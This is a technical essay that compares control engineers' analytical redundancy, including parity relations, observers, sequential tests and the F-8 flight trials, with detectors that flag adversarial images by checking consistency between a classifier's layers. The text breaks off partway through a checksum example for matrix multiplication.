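# Analytical Redundancy as a Model for Detecting Adversarial Inputs from Disagreement Between a Neural Network's Layers

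## Faults, adversarial inputs and the proposed comparison

Analytical redundancy is a control engineering technique for detecting faults in a machine. Engineers write a mathematical model of how the machine's existing signals relate to each other, rather than installing a second copy of every sensor, and a monitor checks whether the signals still fit the model. Engineers call the disagreement a residual, which is a number or list of numbers that stays near zero while the signals fit the model and grows when they do not.

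A monitor of this kind might also be useful for neural networks that classify images. A small, deliberate change to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make such a network give a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial input. The network computes its label in a series of steps, called layers, and a monitor can read the result of each one. It could therefore check whether these results relate to each other as they do for unaltered, or "clean", pictures. Several detectors do roughly this. How much they share with the control engineer's method depends on what in a network corresponds to each part of that method.

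### Checking a sensor against a model

A controlled system consists of a physical process (the "plant"), sensors that measure it, a controller that computes a command from the measurements, and actuators that carry out the command. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (Lesi, Juliato and colleagues, 2021) uses a lane-keeping car as its example. A camera measures the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane, the controller computes a steering angle, the steering motor applies it, and the loop repeats.

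*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of at least one property or parameter of the system from its usual condition, and a failure as a permanent interruption of what the system is able to do. A camera has a fault if it slips in its mount and has failed if it permanently stops producing images. Chow's MIT doctoral thesis, *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980), uses "failure" more loosely, for any unexpected change that degrades performance, even when nothing has physically broken.

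The traditional way to detect a faulty sensor is to install several and compare their readings. The Boeing 777 runs its flight control software on three computing modules, each with three dissimilar processors, and has similar redundancy in its sensors. This redundancy adds more weight, power consumption and expense than a small uncrewed aircraft can accommodate. In *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues analyzed two designs for detecting altimeter faults. In the duplicated design, two identical sensors each convert air pressure into an altitude, and the residual is the difference between the two altitudes. The analytical design uses one altimeter, an airspeed probe and a measurement of the flight path angle. An aircraft flying at speed *V* and climbing at angle *γ* gains height at the rate *V* sin *γ*, so adding up that rate over time gives a second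 altitude to compare with the altimeter's.

For a gentle climb and an alarm threshold of 9 metres, Wheeler and colleagues calculated a false alarm probability of 2.7% per reading for the duplicated sensors and about 2.0% for the model-based check. However, the probability that a fault was present and unflagged was higher for the model-based check, at 4.5 in a million compared with 1 in a million for the duplicated sensors. They chose the parameters to demonstrate a method of analysis, so these figures do not show which design is better in general. In the model-based design, the same pressure port feeds both the altimeter and the airspeed calculation, so a blocked port disturbs both sides of the comparison.

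Chow defined analytical redundancy as the relationship among sensor outputs and actuator inputs that the system's dynamics impose when nothing has failed. If the signals violate the relationship, one of the components involved in it must have failed. In practice, noise and modelling errors can also cause violations, so detection needs a threshold. Detection has two stages, generating residuals and then deciding whether they are large enough, or have the right pattern, to declare a failure.

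Some relationships are better suited to this purpose than others. In Chow's example, an aircraft's velocity and acceleration are related in two ways. Acceleration is exactly the rate of change of velocity. It also depends on velocity through the aerodynamic forces on the airframe, but engineers know this dependence only from measurement, and their model of it can be rather inaccurate. Errors in the aerodynamic model therefore affect a check based on the second relationship but not one based on the first.

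### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

An image classifier is a chain of functions. The first layer turns the image *x* into *z*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), the second computes *z*₂ = *f*₂(*z*₁), and so on up to the last hidden layer, whose output is *z*_L. This is the notation of *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), which presents a recent detector of adversarial inputs. The numbers in each *z* are that layer's activations. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a layer slides many small filters across its input, and the array of activations that one filter produces is a feature map. For instance, a filter that responds to vertical edges produces a map of where those edges are.

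A final layer converts *z*_L into logits, one number for each class the network knows. The softmax step then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*_c = exp(*ℓ*_c) / Σ_j exp(*ℓ*_j)

where *ℓ*_c is the logit of class *c*. The network answers with the class that has the largest *p*, and that value is its output confidence.

An adversarial input is *x* + *δ*, where *δ* is a perturbation that the attacker keeps within some limit. A common limit is 8/255, meaning that no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Attackers usually find *δ* by following gradients, as training does, but they adjust the pixels to raise the network's error instead of adjusting the weights to lower it. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) describes adversarial examples as inputs crafted to induce high-confidence mistakes,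 so an alarm triggered only by low confidence would miss many of them.

A detector runs alongside the classifier, computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Its performance depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A static attacker targets the classifier and ignores the detector. Yun and colleagues call this "limited knowledge", although the attacker has full access to the classifier. An adaptive attacker also knows the detector and optimises against both. In one of their tests, the attacker searches for a *δ* that makes the classifier's error large and the detector's score small, with a weight *λ* on the detector's score.

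Two measures that recur in this literature are the false positive rate and AUC. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. At a rate of 5%, a system that processes a million clean images a day raises 50,000 false alarms. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random scoring gives an AUC of 50%. Because AUC covers all thresholds, a high value does not guarantee good detection at the threshold used in practice.

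System robust accuracy measures the classifier and detector together. Among inputs that the classifier gets right before any attack, it is the share on which the attack fails, either because the label does not change or because the detector flags the input. If an attacker changes the labels of 900 out of 1,000 such inputs and the detector flags 700 of those 900, the attack succeeds on 200 and system robust accuracy is 80%. A detector that flagged every input would score 100%, so the number means little without the false positive rate.

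A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of measure and attacker. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Yun and colleagues report an AUC of 99.99% for their combined detector against AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, which in this test did not take the detector into account. When they optimised an attack against the detector's score, within the 8/255 limit, system robust accuracy was 21% to 23% at a false positive rate of 5%. Allowing the detector to flag half of all clean images raised this accuracy to between 69% and 75%.

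### The comparison, term by term

The proposal is to treat a network's layers as the instruments of a controlled system and to look for adversarial inputs the way engineers look for faults.

| In a controlled system | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Activations of a layer, or the output confidence |
| Physical model that ties the readings together | Relation between layers, or between a layer and the output, that holds on clean inputs |
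| Fault | Adversarial perturbation of the input |
| Residual | Gap between a layer's activations and what the relation predicts for them |
| False alarm | Clean input that the detector flags |
| Fault isolation: finding the failed component from the pattern of residuals | Finding the affected layers, or the type of attack, from the pattern of disagreement |

Let *z*_k be the output of an earlier layer and *z*_L the output of the last hidden layer. A function *R*, fitted only on clean images, estimates *z*_k from *z*_L. For a new image, the residual is *r* = *z*_k − *R*(*z*_L), and the detector raises an alarm when the length of *r* exceeds a threshold. One half of Yun and colleagues' detector works almost exactly this way, with small auxiliary networks as *R*. The hope is that a perturbation strong enough to change the label will alter some layers in ways that *R* cannot reproduce, because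 it has learned only from clean images.

*R* must be fitted to data because the network's own equations cannot serve as a check. Layer *k* + 1 always equals *f*_{k+1}(*z*_k) exactly, whether the image is clean or adversarial, so a residual built on that equation would always be zero. The fitted relation between layers is empirical and only as good as its data, so it resembles Chow's aerodynamics more than the exact link between velocity and acceleration. Control engineers also use fitted relations. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) trains small neural networks on simulated fault-free data to predict a system's signals, and cautions that the model is not expected to be valid at operating points the training data did not cover.

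The fault is the loosest match in the table. A network under attack has no fault by IFAC's definition, because its weights are unchanged and every layer computes what it should; only the input has changed. Chow's broader sense of failure, any unexpected change that degrades performance, fits better. Another better fit is a form of sabotage in Lesi and colleagues' attack model, in which the attacker disturbs a measurement physically, with electromagnetic fields, mechanical force or heat, and leaves the electronics intact. This match is still imperfect, because such an attacker can disturb one sensor without disturbing the others, while all the layers of a network depend on the same image.

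### Where the idea has appeared

Control engineers had been studying analytical redundancy for decades by the time neural networks became a security concern. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky argued that a detection system's robustness depends mainly on how it generates its residuals. They organised the available checks using parity relations, which are combinations of measurements in which the system's unknown state cancels out.

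Security researchers later adopted the method to detect intruders as well as faulty parts. Lesi and colleagues, a team at Intel, call analytical redundancy the basic principle behind intrusion detectors that use a physical model of the system. They also found that the usual design can miss an attack. In their simulation, an attacker who injected extra steering commands pushed the car out of its lane, but the residuals of the car's motion stayed small because the car was responding normally to the wrong commands. They added a second model, of the controller, whose residual did respond to the attack. An adversarial image poses much the same difficulty, since each layer responds correctly to whatever input it receives.

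Control engineers have also begun to monitor systems that contain neural networks. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, calculate upper and lower bounds for the network's output and the system's state, and use them to detect faults in a simulated adaptive cruise control. They look for faults in the system's outputs and actuators, not inside the network.

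Among defences against adversarial inputs, *DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) is the nearest precedent in vocabulary, as it calls its method "Modular Robust Redundancy". Each redundancy module for a hidden layer is a copy of the classifier, retrained so that clean images of the same class cluster tightly at that layer. The module raises an alarm when an image lands too far from the cluster of its predicted class. On handwritten digits, against an attacker who knew about the defence, sixteen modules stopped 84% of attacks at a false positive rate of 27.6%, and 66% at a rate of 8.4%. The method is something of a hybrid of hardware and analytical redundancy, because the copies resemble duplicated hardware while the test compares a layer with the output.

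Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, proposed treating adversarial examples as external faults, which arrive with the input. Earlier work on fault tolerance in neural networks had mostly dealt with internal faults, such as neurons that stop working. The researchers tested networks on photographs of house numbers and measured how much information the predictions still carried about the true label as attacks grew stronger. A network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, degraded more gradually than one trained without it, but was less accurate on clean images (90% against 94%).

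This study examines tolerance and includes no alarm. In 1980, Chow distinguished between making a system insensitive to certain failures without detecting them, which worsens performance in normal conditions, and detecting the failures explicitly. Layer checks take the second approach.

No published work appears to apply the term "analytical redundancy" to the layers of a neural network. The comparison is mostly implicit in the detection literature, and many methods that look inside the network do not quite fit it. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) rejects inputs whose features look anomalous at different layers. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) trains a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, at each of several hidden layers and passes the resulting features to another classifier. *Observer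 Networks* attaches small networks that judge the output of individual hidden layers. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a whole group of detectors as measuring the difference between benign and adversarial feature maps. Checking whether one layer looks normal is more like checking that a gauge is within its usual range than comparing it with another gauge. Strict analytical redundancy requires a relation between two signals, as in Yun and colleagues' reconstruction of earlier layers from the last one.

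Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare the outputs of different vision tasks on the same scene instead of comparing layers. The tasks include object detection, which locates objects, and instance segmentation, which traces their outlines. They report an AUC of 99.9% within the attacker model they considered. The relation they test comes from the scene itself, since if one task finds a car, the other should too. In that respect, it is closer to the relation between the altimeter and the airspeed probe than any relation fitted between hidden layers is.

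## How control engineers turn redundant signals into fault alarms

Chow and Willsky showed how to find parity relations systematically in systems with linear equations.

### Combining measurements so that the unknowns cancel

Suppose that *m* sensors measure a system whose condition at a given moment depends on *n* unknown numbers. These numbers form a vector *x*, called the state. If every sensor responds linearly to the state, the readings are

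*y* = *Cx* + *e* + *f*

where *y* lists the readings, *e* is noise and *f* is the error that any faults add. Each row of the matrix *C* describes how one sensor responds to the state. An engineer does not know *x*, so a single reading cannot reveal whether its sensor is working. But when there are more sensors than unknowns, some combinations of readings do not depend on *x* at all. To find them, the engineer looks for a matrix *V* with *VC* = 0 and multiplies the readings by it:

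*r* = *Vy* = *VCx* + *Ve* + *Vf* = *Ve* + *Vf*

The state cancels out, so the residual *r* depends only on noise and faults. Each row of *V* is a parity relation. If the sensors together determine the state, there are *m* − *n* independent relations.

Consider two pipes that join into a third, with a flow meter on each. The state consists of two unknown flows, *x*₁ and *x*₂, because the third flow must be their sum. The meter readings are *z*₁ = *x*₁, *z*₂ = *x*₂ and *z*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the rows of *C* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Three sensors and two unknowns leave one relation, *V* = (1, 1, −1), which gives

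*r* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃

Readings of (2, 3, 5) give a residual of 0. If the first meter reads 1 too high, the readings become (3, 3, 5) and the residual is 1. The residual is also 1 if the second meter reads 1 too high or the third reads 1 too low, so this relation can detect a fault but cannot identify the faulty meter.

*Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1985) describes the same calculation geometrically. The three readings are the coordinates of a point, which lies on the plane *z*₃ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ when there is no noise or fault. The parity space is the set of directions perpendicular to that plane, and the residual measures how far the point has moved off it. Errors that keep the point on the plane do not affect the residual. For example, if the first and third meters both read 1 too high, the residual is still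 0. Such matching errors are unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker could arrange them.

### Relations over time

Many systems have too few sensors for a relation of this kind at any single moment. Past readings can make up the shortfall. Suppose the state changes from one time step to the next according to

*x*(*k* + 1) = *Ax*(*k*) + *Bu*(*k*)

where *u* lists the commands sent to the actuators. The next reading is then *CAx*(*k*) plus a known contribution from the commands, the one after that is *CA*²*x*(*k*) plus another known contribution, and so on. A whole window of readings therefore depends on a single unknown state, the one at the start of the window. Each further step adds more readings but no more unknowns, so eventually some combination cancels the state.

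Chow points out that this works even for one sensor, because its present reading can always be related to enough of its own past readings and the past commands. Such a relation can serve as a self-test for the sensor if the actuators are known to be working. Relations over time can also expose actuator faults, unlike relations among simultaneous sensor readings. In Chow's example, a vehicle's next velocity depends on its present velocity, reduced by friction and drag, and on the commanded engine force. If the velocity sensor is working but the relation fails, the engine is not delivering the commanded force.

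The altitude check relates measurements taken at different times. An aircraft flying at 100 m/s and climbing at 3 degrees gains 100 × sin 3° ≈ 5.2 metres each second, or about 52 metres in 10 seconds. If the altimeter shows no change in that time, the residual is 52 metres. With the 9-metre threshold that Wheeler and colleagues used, the alarm would sound in less than two seconds.

Adding up the climb rate also adds up its errors. If the measured climb angle is wrong by a constant 0.2 degrees, the error in the calculated altitude grows by about 0.35 metres each second and crosses the 9-metre threshold after 26 seconds, even though the altimeter is fine. To limit this drift, Wheeler and colleagues passed the altitude difference through a "washout" filter, which gradually removes any constant part of it. But the filter can also hide a small, constant fault.

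### Observers

Chow compares three ways of turning one relation into a residual. The relation is that velocity at the next step equals present velocity plus acceleration times the length of the step, *T*. An engineer can compute the mismatch directly from the latest readings:

*r*(*k*) = *v*(*k*) − *v*(*k* − 1) − *Ta*(*k* − 1)

Alternatively, the engineer can start from one velocity reading, predict all later velocities from the accelerometer alone, and compare each prediction with the velocity sensor. The remaining option is an observer, which makes the same prediction but corrects it at every step by a fraction *h* of the latest residual:

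*v̂*(*k* + 1) = *v̂*(*k*) + *Ta*(*k*) + *hr*(*k*), with *r*(*k*) = *v*(*k*) − *v̂*(*k*)

where *v̂* is the predicted velocity. The choice affects how long a fault remains visible.

| Form of residual | Effect of a constant velocity-sensor error | Effect of a constant accelerometer error | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mismatch | Appears for one step, then vanishes | Constant offset | Does not build up |
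| Uncorrected prediction | Constant offset | Grows steadily | Builds up |
| Observer | Fades gradually | Settles at a constant offset | Stays bounded |

With *h* = 0.1, for instance, the residual from a velocity-sensor error shrinks by 10% at each step, so only 12% of it remains after 20 steps. The correction that keeps noise under control also pulls the prediction towards the faulty sensor. A decision rule that waits too long can therefore miss a fault that was easy to detect at first.

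For a larger system, an observer predicts the whole state from the model and multiplies the prediction by *C* to get the predicted readings. It then corrects the state prediction by multiplying the difference between actual and predicted readings by a matrix of gains. The best-known version is the Kalman filter, whose gains depend on the noise levels. When there are no faults, its successive residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with each other, which simplifies the statistics of the decision stage. Other designs choose the gains so that a particular fault always pushes the residual in a known direction.

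Observers and parity relations use the same redundancy. Nyberg and Nielsen, in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, extended Chow and Willsky's scheme so that it can produce every residual generator for a linear system.

### Deciding when a residual is too large

If the noise in a single residual follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, an alarm at |*r*| > 2.576*σ* will sound for 1% of fault-free readings. For several residuals together, engineers often use

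*g* = *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*

where *S* is the covariance matrix of the residuals when there is no fault. Dividing by *S* gives less weight to noisy residuals and avoids counting shared noise twice. Without a fault, *g* follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are independent residuals. The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 6.63 for one residual (the square of 2.576), 9.21 for two and 11.34 for three.

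Suppose each flow meter has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The residual *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ then has a variance of 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. A fault of 1 gives *g* ≈ 33 before noise is added, far above the threshold of 6.63. A fault of 0.3 gives *g* = 3, and a test on single readings would catch it only about 20% of the time.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these small faults but cause more false alarms. A 1% rate is already high, because a system that takes 100 readings per second would raise one false alarm every second on average. Engineers therefore combine evidence from several readings. The average of 16 independent readings has a quarter of the noise of a single one, so a fault of 0.3 becomes almost seven standard deviations. This delays the alarm, because the system has to collect the readings first.

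The sequential probability ratio test adjusts the delay to the evidence. It compares two hypotheses, that the residual has a mean of *μ* because of a fault or that it has a mean of zero. Each new reading adds

(*μ*/*σ*²)(*r* − *μ*/2)

to a running total, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the readings are under the fault hypothesis. The test declares a fault if the total rises above an upper limit, accepts that there is no fault if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading. For an error probability of one in 10,000 in each direction, the limits are about +9.2 and −9.2. With *μ* = 0.3 in the flow-meter example, each reading moves the total by 1.5 on average, so a decision typically takes six or seven readings. Deckert (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis for the F-8 Digital*, chose this test as his starting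 point partly because it needs the fewest readings on average for given error probabilities.

These calculations assume that the noise is independent from one reading to the next and that the residual averages zero when there is no fault. A small constant error in the model violates the second assumption. Taking more readings then strengthens the false evidence of a fault, because the error accumulates in the running total.

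### Finding the faulty component

An engineer needs more relations to identify which flow meter is faulty. A fourth meter on the first pipe and a fifth on the second give five readings for two unknown flows, which leaves three independent relations. In the fault signature matrix below, a 1 means that a fault in the meter affects the residual, and a 0 means that it does not.

| Residual | Meter 1 (first pipe) | Meter 2 (second pipe) | Meter 3 (joined pipe) | Meter 4 (first pipe) | Meter 5 (second pipe) |
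|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *z*₁ − *z*₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *z*₂ − *z*₅ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is different, so the pattern of alarms identifies any single faulty meter. If the top two residuals react and the bottom one does not, the fault is in meter 1. Majority voting on each pipe separately would take three meters per pipe, or nine in all.

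Diagnosis methods differ in how they interpret the absence of an alarm. In Chow's generalised voting scheme, a relation that still holds rules out a fault in any of its components. If only *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ reacts, the fault must be in meter 3. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) uses consistency-based diagnosis, which draws conclusions only from alarms. A small fault in meter 1 might push one residual over its threshold but not the other, so meters 1, 2 and 3 all remain suspects. This approach makes more allowance for missed detections but is very sensitive to false alarms, which can eliminate the correct explanation.

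A system can also misidentify a fault by deciding too soon. In one of Chow's examples, a sensor's present reading appears in one relation and its previous reading in another, so a fault in that sensor violates the second relation one step after the first. If the system decided immediately, it would attribute the fault to an actuator, but waiting one more step would let it identify the sensor.

The matrix of ones and zeros ignores the relative sizes of the residuals. A fault in sensor *j* moves *r* along the direction given by the *j*th column of *V*, whatever the size of the fault. Two relations may therefore be enough to distinguish many sensors, if their columns point in different directions. For example, Deckert notes that five gyroscopes mounted at skewed angles could isolate a single failure, whereas the aircraft he studied carried nine in three aligned sets for this task. Because rotation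 has three components, five readings give two relations. After one gyroscope fails, the remaining four give only one relation, which can detect a second failure but not locate it.

When the relations span several time steps, a fault whose size changes can move the residual anywhere within a plane or larger subspace instead of along a single direction. The subspaces of different faults may overlap. Engineers can then separate the faults by assuming how each one develops, such as a constant offset or a steady drift, but the diagnosis depends on that assumption.

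### Allowing for errors in the model

Suppose the junction in the flow-meter example leaks, and the engineer knows only that it loses between 0% and 4% of the flow. If the first two pipes carry true flows of 2 and 3, the third carries between 4.8 and 5, so the residual *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ is between 0 and 0.2 before any noise or meter fault. The threshold must allow for that 0.2 to avoid false alarms, so a meter fault of similar size can go unnoticed.

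Better coefficients reduce the problem. The residual 0.98(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *z*₃ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so its worst case is half as large. But no choice of coefficients makes the residual zero for every possible leak. Lou and colleagues give a geometric reason, which is that each possible model has its own plane of fault-free readings, and in general no direction is perpendicular to all of them.

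Chow and Willsky's minimax design makes this choice systematically. It selects the coefficients that make the residual as small as possible in the worst case:

minimise over *α* the maximum over *γ* of E[*r*(*α*, *γ*)²]

where *α* contains the coefficients of the sensor readings, *γ* contains the uncertain parameters of the model, and E is the average over the noise and the state. The coefficients in *α* must have a combined length of one, because otherwise the best solution would be to set them all to zero. Chow calls the resulting worst-case value the parity error. He then compares relations by the size of the residual that a given fault would produce, divided by the square root of the parity error. A relation with a small parity error is of little use if it barely responds to the fault in question.

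The best coefficients also depend on the operating conditions. If the flows in the leaking junction are ten times larger, so is the error from the leak. Chow therefore suggests calculating coefficients in advance for different operating points and switching between them. In a numerical example with three sensors and two uncertain parameters, he found that the best coefficients for the same relation changed substantially between operating points. Relations that were not exact for any value of the uncertain parameters also often had smaller parity errors than relations that would have been exact if the parameters were known, so an approximate relation can be the more reliable check when the model is uncertain.

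The minimax design is hard to compute. Lou and colleagues, including Willsky, later described it as an extremely complex optimisation problem that engineers must solve again for each relation. Their alternative represents the uncertainty as a finite list of possible models, combines the matrices for all of them, and applies a standard technique called singular value decomposition once. This produces a full list of relations, ranked from most to least robust. The method minimises an average error across the models instead of the worst-case error, so it protects less against a single unfavourable model.

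### Flight tests on the F-8

NASA tested these ideas on the F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire, a research aircraft with computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. NASA wanted the aircraft to carry two sensors of each type instead of three and still operate safely after one failed. A disagreement between two identical sensors shows that one is faulty, but not which one. Analytical redundancy could identify the faulty sensor by comparing each with other types of sensor. An earlier report, *Reliable dual-redundant sensor failure detection and identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW*, describes successful trials on a simulator and on recorded flight data with artificial sensor failures.

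Deckert's system monitored ten types of instrument on 13 flights between September 1979 and July 1981, totalling about nine hours. It ran in parallel with the aircraft's existing fault detection and did not affect the controls. For each pair of sensors, it flagged a possible fault when the average difference between their readings exceeded a threshold. It then ran a modified sequential test on each of the two sensors, using their relations with other instruments. To allow for model error, the modified test reduced the evidence for a fault at each step by the largest amount that ordinary sensor and modelling errors could have contributed.

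Most of the faults in the trials were artificial errors that software added to the sensor signals. In steady flight, the system took an average of 0.3 seconds to identify a faulty lateral accelerometer and 0.9 seconds to identify a faulty pitch rate gyroscope. A faulty longitudinal accelerometer took about seven seconds because the test had to allow for changes in the wind. The system also encountered two real failures. When one of the two vanes that measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow failed, the system identified the faulty vane 24 seconds before the existing software detected any problem. When a computer failed and all the signals it read jumped to their extreme values, the system took no more than 1.3 seconds to declare them all failed.

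The tests also showed that the method depends heavily on the details of the sensors. In shallow turns, the altimeters provided only a weak check on the vertical accelerometer, although Deckert's team had expected this check to be the strongest. The altimeters responded with a lag and an uncertain error of between 10 and 30 metres, so the tolerance had to be large. In tight turns, the system had difficulty identifying one fault in the vertical accelerometer. The team traced the problem to the two Mach meters, which measure speed relative to the speed of sound. Both drew air from the same pressure openings and were wrong by the same amount, so comparing them did not expose the error. When the team removed this error from the recorded data and ran the system again, it identified the accelerometer fault easily.

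Deckert concluded that determining whether a persistent residual came from a fault or a modelling error mattered more than an optimal decision rule. He also cautioned that nine hours was too short to measure false alarm and missed alarm rates, and that the painstaking analysis used to set the tolerances would be impractical for a whole fleet.

### Why airliners still carry duplicate hardware

About thirty years after those flights, commercial aircraft still relied mainly on physical redundancy. Hu and Seiler, in *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems*, give the Airbus A380's monitors for unwanted oscillations as an example of analytical redundancy already in use. The main obstacle they describe is certification, because manufacturers typically have to show aviation authorities that flight control electronics will have no more than one catastrophic failure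 per billion flight hours.

For duplicated hardware, engineers can calculate the risk from the failure rates of the components, which they know from experience. Analytical redundancy adds the performance of a detection algorithm to the calculation. Hu and Seiler analyse a system with a main sensor, a backup, and an analytical check that decides when to switch. Its probability of failure in one hour is approximately

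*q*(1 − *D*) + *Dq*² + *Fq*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the probability that a sensor fails during the hour, *D* is the probability that the check detects a failure in time, and *F* is the probability of a false alarm during the hour. The terms correspond to an undetected failure of the main sensor, the failure of both sensors, and a false alarm that switches to a backup that fails.

In their example, each sensor fails once in 1,000 hours on average, so *q* is about 0.001. A system with one sensor fails about once in 1,000 hours, and a system with three sensors and majority voting fails about three times in a million hours. By their formula, two sensors and an analytical check could match that rate if the check missed only one failure in 1,000 and had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each hour. At 100 readings per second, that allows a false alarm probability of roughly three in a billion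 per reading. Neither design would come close to one failure in a billion hours with sensors this unreliable.

Such a low rate is difficult to demonstrate because simulations need an enormous number of runs to observe events this rare. The formula avoids this problem, but it assumes that the sensors fail independently and that the check's decisions at different moments are independent. Real instruments can violate these assumptions through shared or persistent errors, as the F-8's Mach meters and altimeters did.

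### Learning the relations from data

Writing an accurate physical model takes time and expertise, so engineers increasingly fit a model to data instead. Mohammadi and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use the physical equations to work out which signals belong in each residual and which faults should affect it. They then train neural networks on fault-free data to predict one signal from the others. The residual is the difference between the measured and predicted values.

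Each prediction comes from a group of networks, and each network also estimates how noisy the signal is. The alarm threshold is 2.576 times the predicted standard deviation, so it rises when the signal is naturally more variable. If the networks' predictions differ widely, the system treats the conditions as unfamiliar and does not use that residual to decide whether there is a fault.

They tested the method on a simulation of two water tanks, the exhaust treatment system of a heavy truck, and the air intake system of a gasoline engine. The table compares the method with a fixed threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on the training data. The missed-fault figures are averages across fault types.

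| System | False alarms, fixed threshold | False alarms, new method | Missed faults, fixed threshold | Missed faults, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 50.9% |
| Engine air intake | 2.5% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

The fixed threshold's false alarm rate on new data exceeded its nominal 1%. Some increase is expected because any one of a system's several residuals can raise an alarm, but new operating conditions also contribute. The new method substantially reduced false alarms in all three systems but missed more faults. Some of the additional misses occur because the method makes no decision in unfamiliar conditions, and a fault can itself push the system into conditions that the training data did not cover.

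Learned relations can also make a residual respond to the wrong faults. In the water tank simulation, one residual raised alarms for a blockage after the second tank, which should not have affected it. The researchers attribute this to the network having learned a statistical correlation between signals instead of the physical connection between them. Because such a correlation can still predict fault-free data well, accurate predictions on that data are not enough to show that a residual will respond to the faults it should and no others.

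### Conditions for the method to work

The method depends on three conditions:

- The signals must come from separate measurements. If the third flow "meter" were only a display that added up the other two readings, *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ would be zero whatever happened to the real meters. Partial dependence weakens the check as well, as the shared pressure openings on the F-8 did. What matters is that a fault can affect one side of the relation without affecting the other side to match.

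- Engineers need a model that they can trust under the conditions in which the system operates. It does not have to be exact, but they need to know how wrong it could be in order to set the tolerance. They may not need it to be accurate for long. On the F-8, the relations between different types of sensor only had to hold between the moment when two identical sensors disagreed and the moment when the system identified the faulty one.

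- Faults must not react to the test. A detection probability describes how often a check catches faults of a given kind, and it remains valid only if the faults keep occurring in the same way after engineers install the check. A worn sensor has no information about *V* or the alarm threshold, so it does not adjust its error to satisfy *Vf* = 0 or to stay just below the limit.

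## What redundancy a neural network does and does not contain

A hidden layer can have thousands of activations, but the network calculates all of them from a single image. The network's equations tie each activation to the layer before, and they hold whether or not someone has tampered with the image, so they don't provide redundancy that can reveal tampering.

### Why the network's own equations cannot expose an adversarial input

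Control theorists sometimes treat a neural network as a dynamical system, with layers in place of time steps. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations as the state and the weights as the control input. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) treats the network's input as the initial state, and each layer computes the next state from the current one.

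A layer's output is calculated from the layer before it, with no new measurement. Checking one against the other only repeats that calculation, so a residual based on the network's own equations is always zero, apart from rounding error. An aircraft's next state also depends on its current one, but its altimeter takes a new measurement at each step, which may differ from the prediction.

The algebra of parity relations leads to the same conclusion. Suppose every layer is linear, so that *y* = *Cx*, where *x* is the image and *y* lists the activations of all the layers. A monitor computes the residual *Vy*, using a matrix *V* chosen so that *VC* = 0. An adversarial perturbation *δ* changes the activations by *Cδ* and the residual by *VCδ*, which is zero. In the control engineer's equation *y* = *Cx* + *e* + *f*, the perturbation is part of *x*, whose contribution *V* cancels by design, rather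 than part of the fault *f*.

Extra neurons do not help detect adversarial inputs. If a layer of 128 neurons feeds a layer of 512, the 512 values before the nonlinear step depend on only 128 numbers, so they satisfy at least 384 linear relations, apart from known constants. These relations hold for every image, adversarial or not, so a monitor that checks them cannot distinguish the two.

### Exact relations can detect faulty hardware

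These equations fail only when the computation goes wrong. Processors sometimes return a wrong number without reporting an error, and a flipped bit in memory can change a weight. Engineers have built detectors for both problems, and several of them use exact relations much as analytical redundancy does.

A common method is the checksum. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and if *C* = *AB*, the sums of the rows of *C* must equal *A* times the sums of the rows of *B*. For example:

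- *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which sum to 41 and 93.
- The rows of *B* sum to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by (11, 15) also gives 41 and 93.

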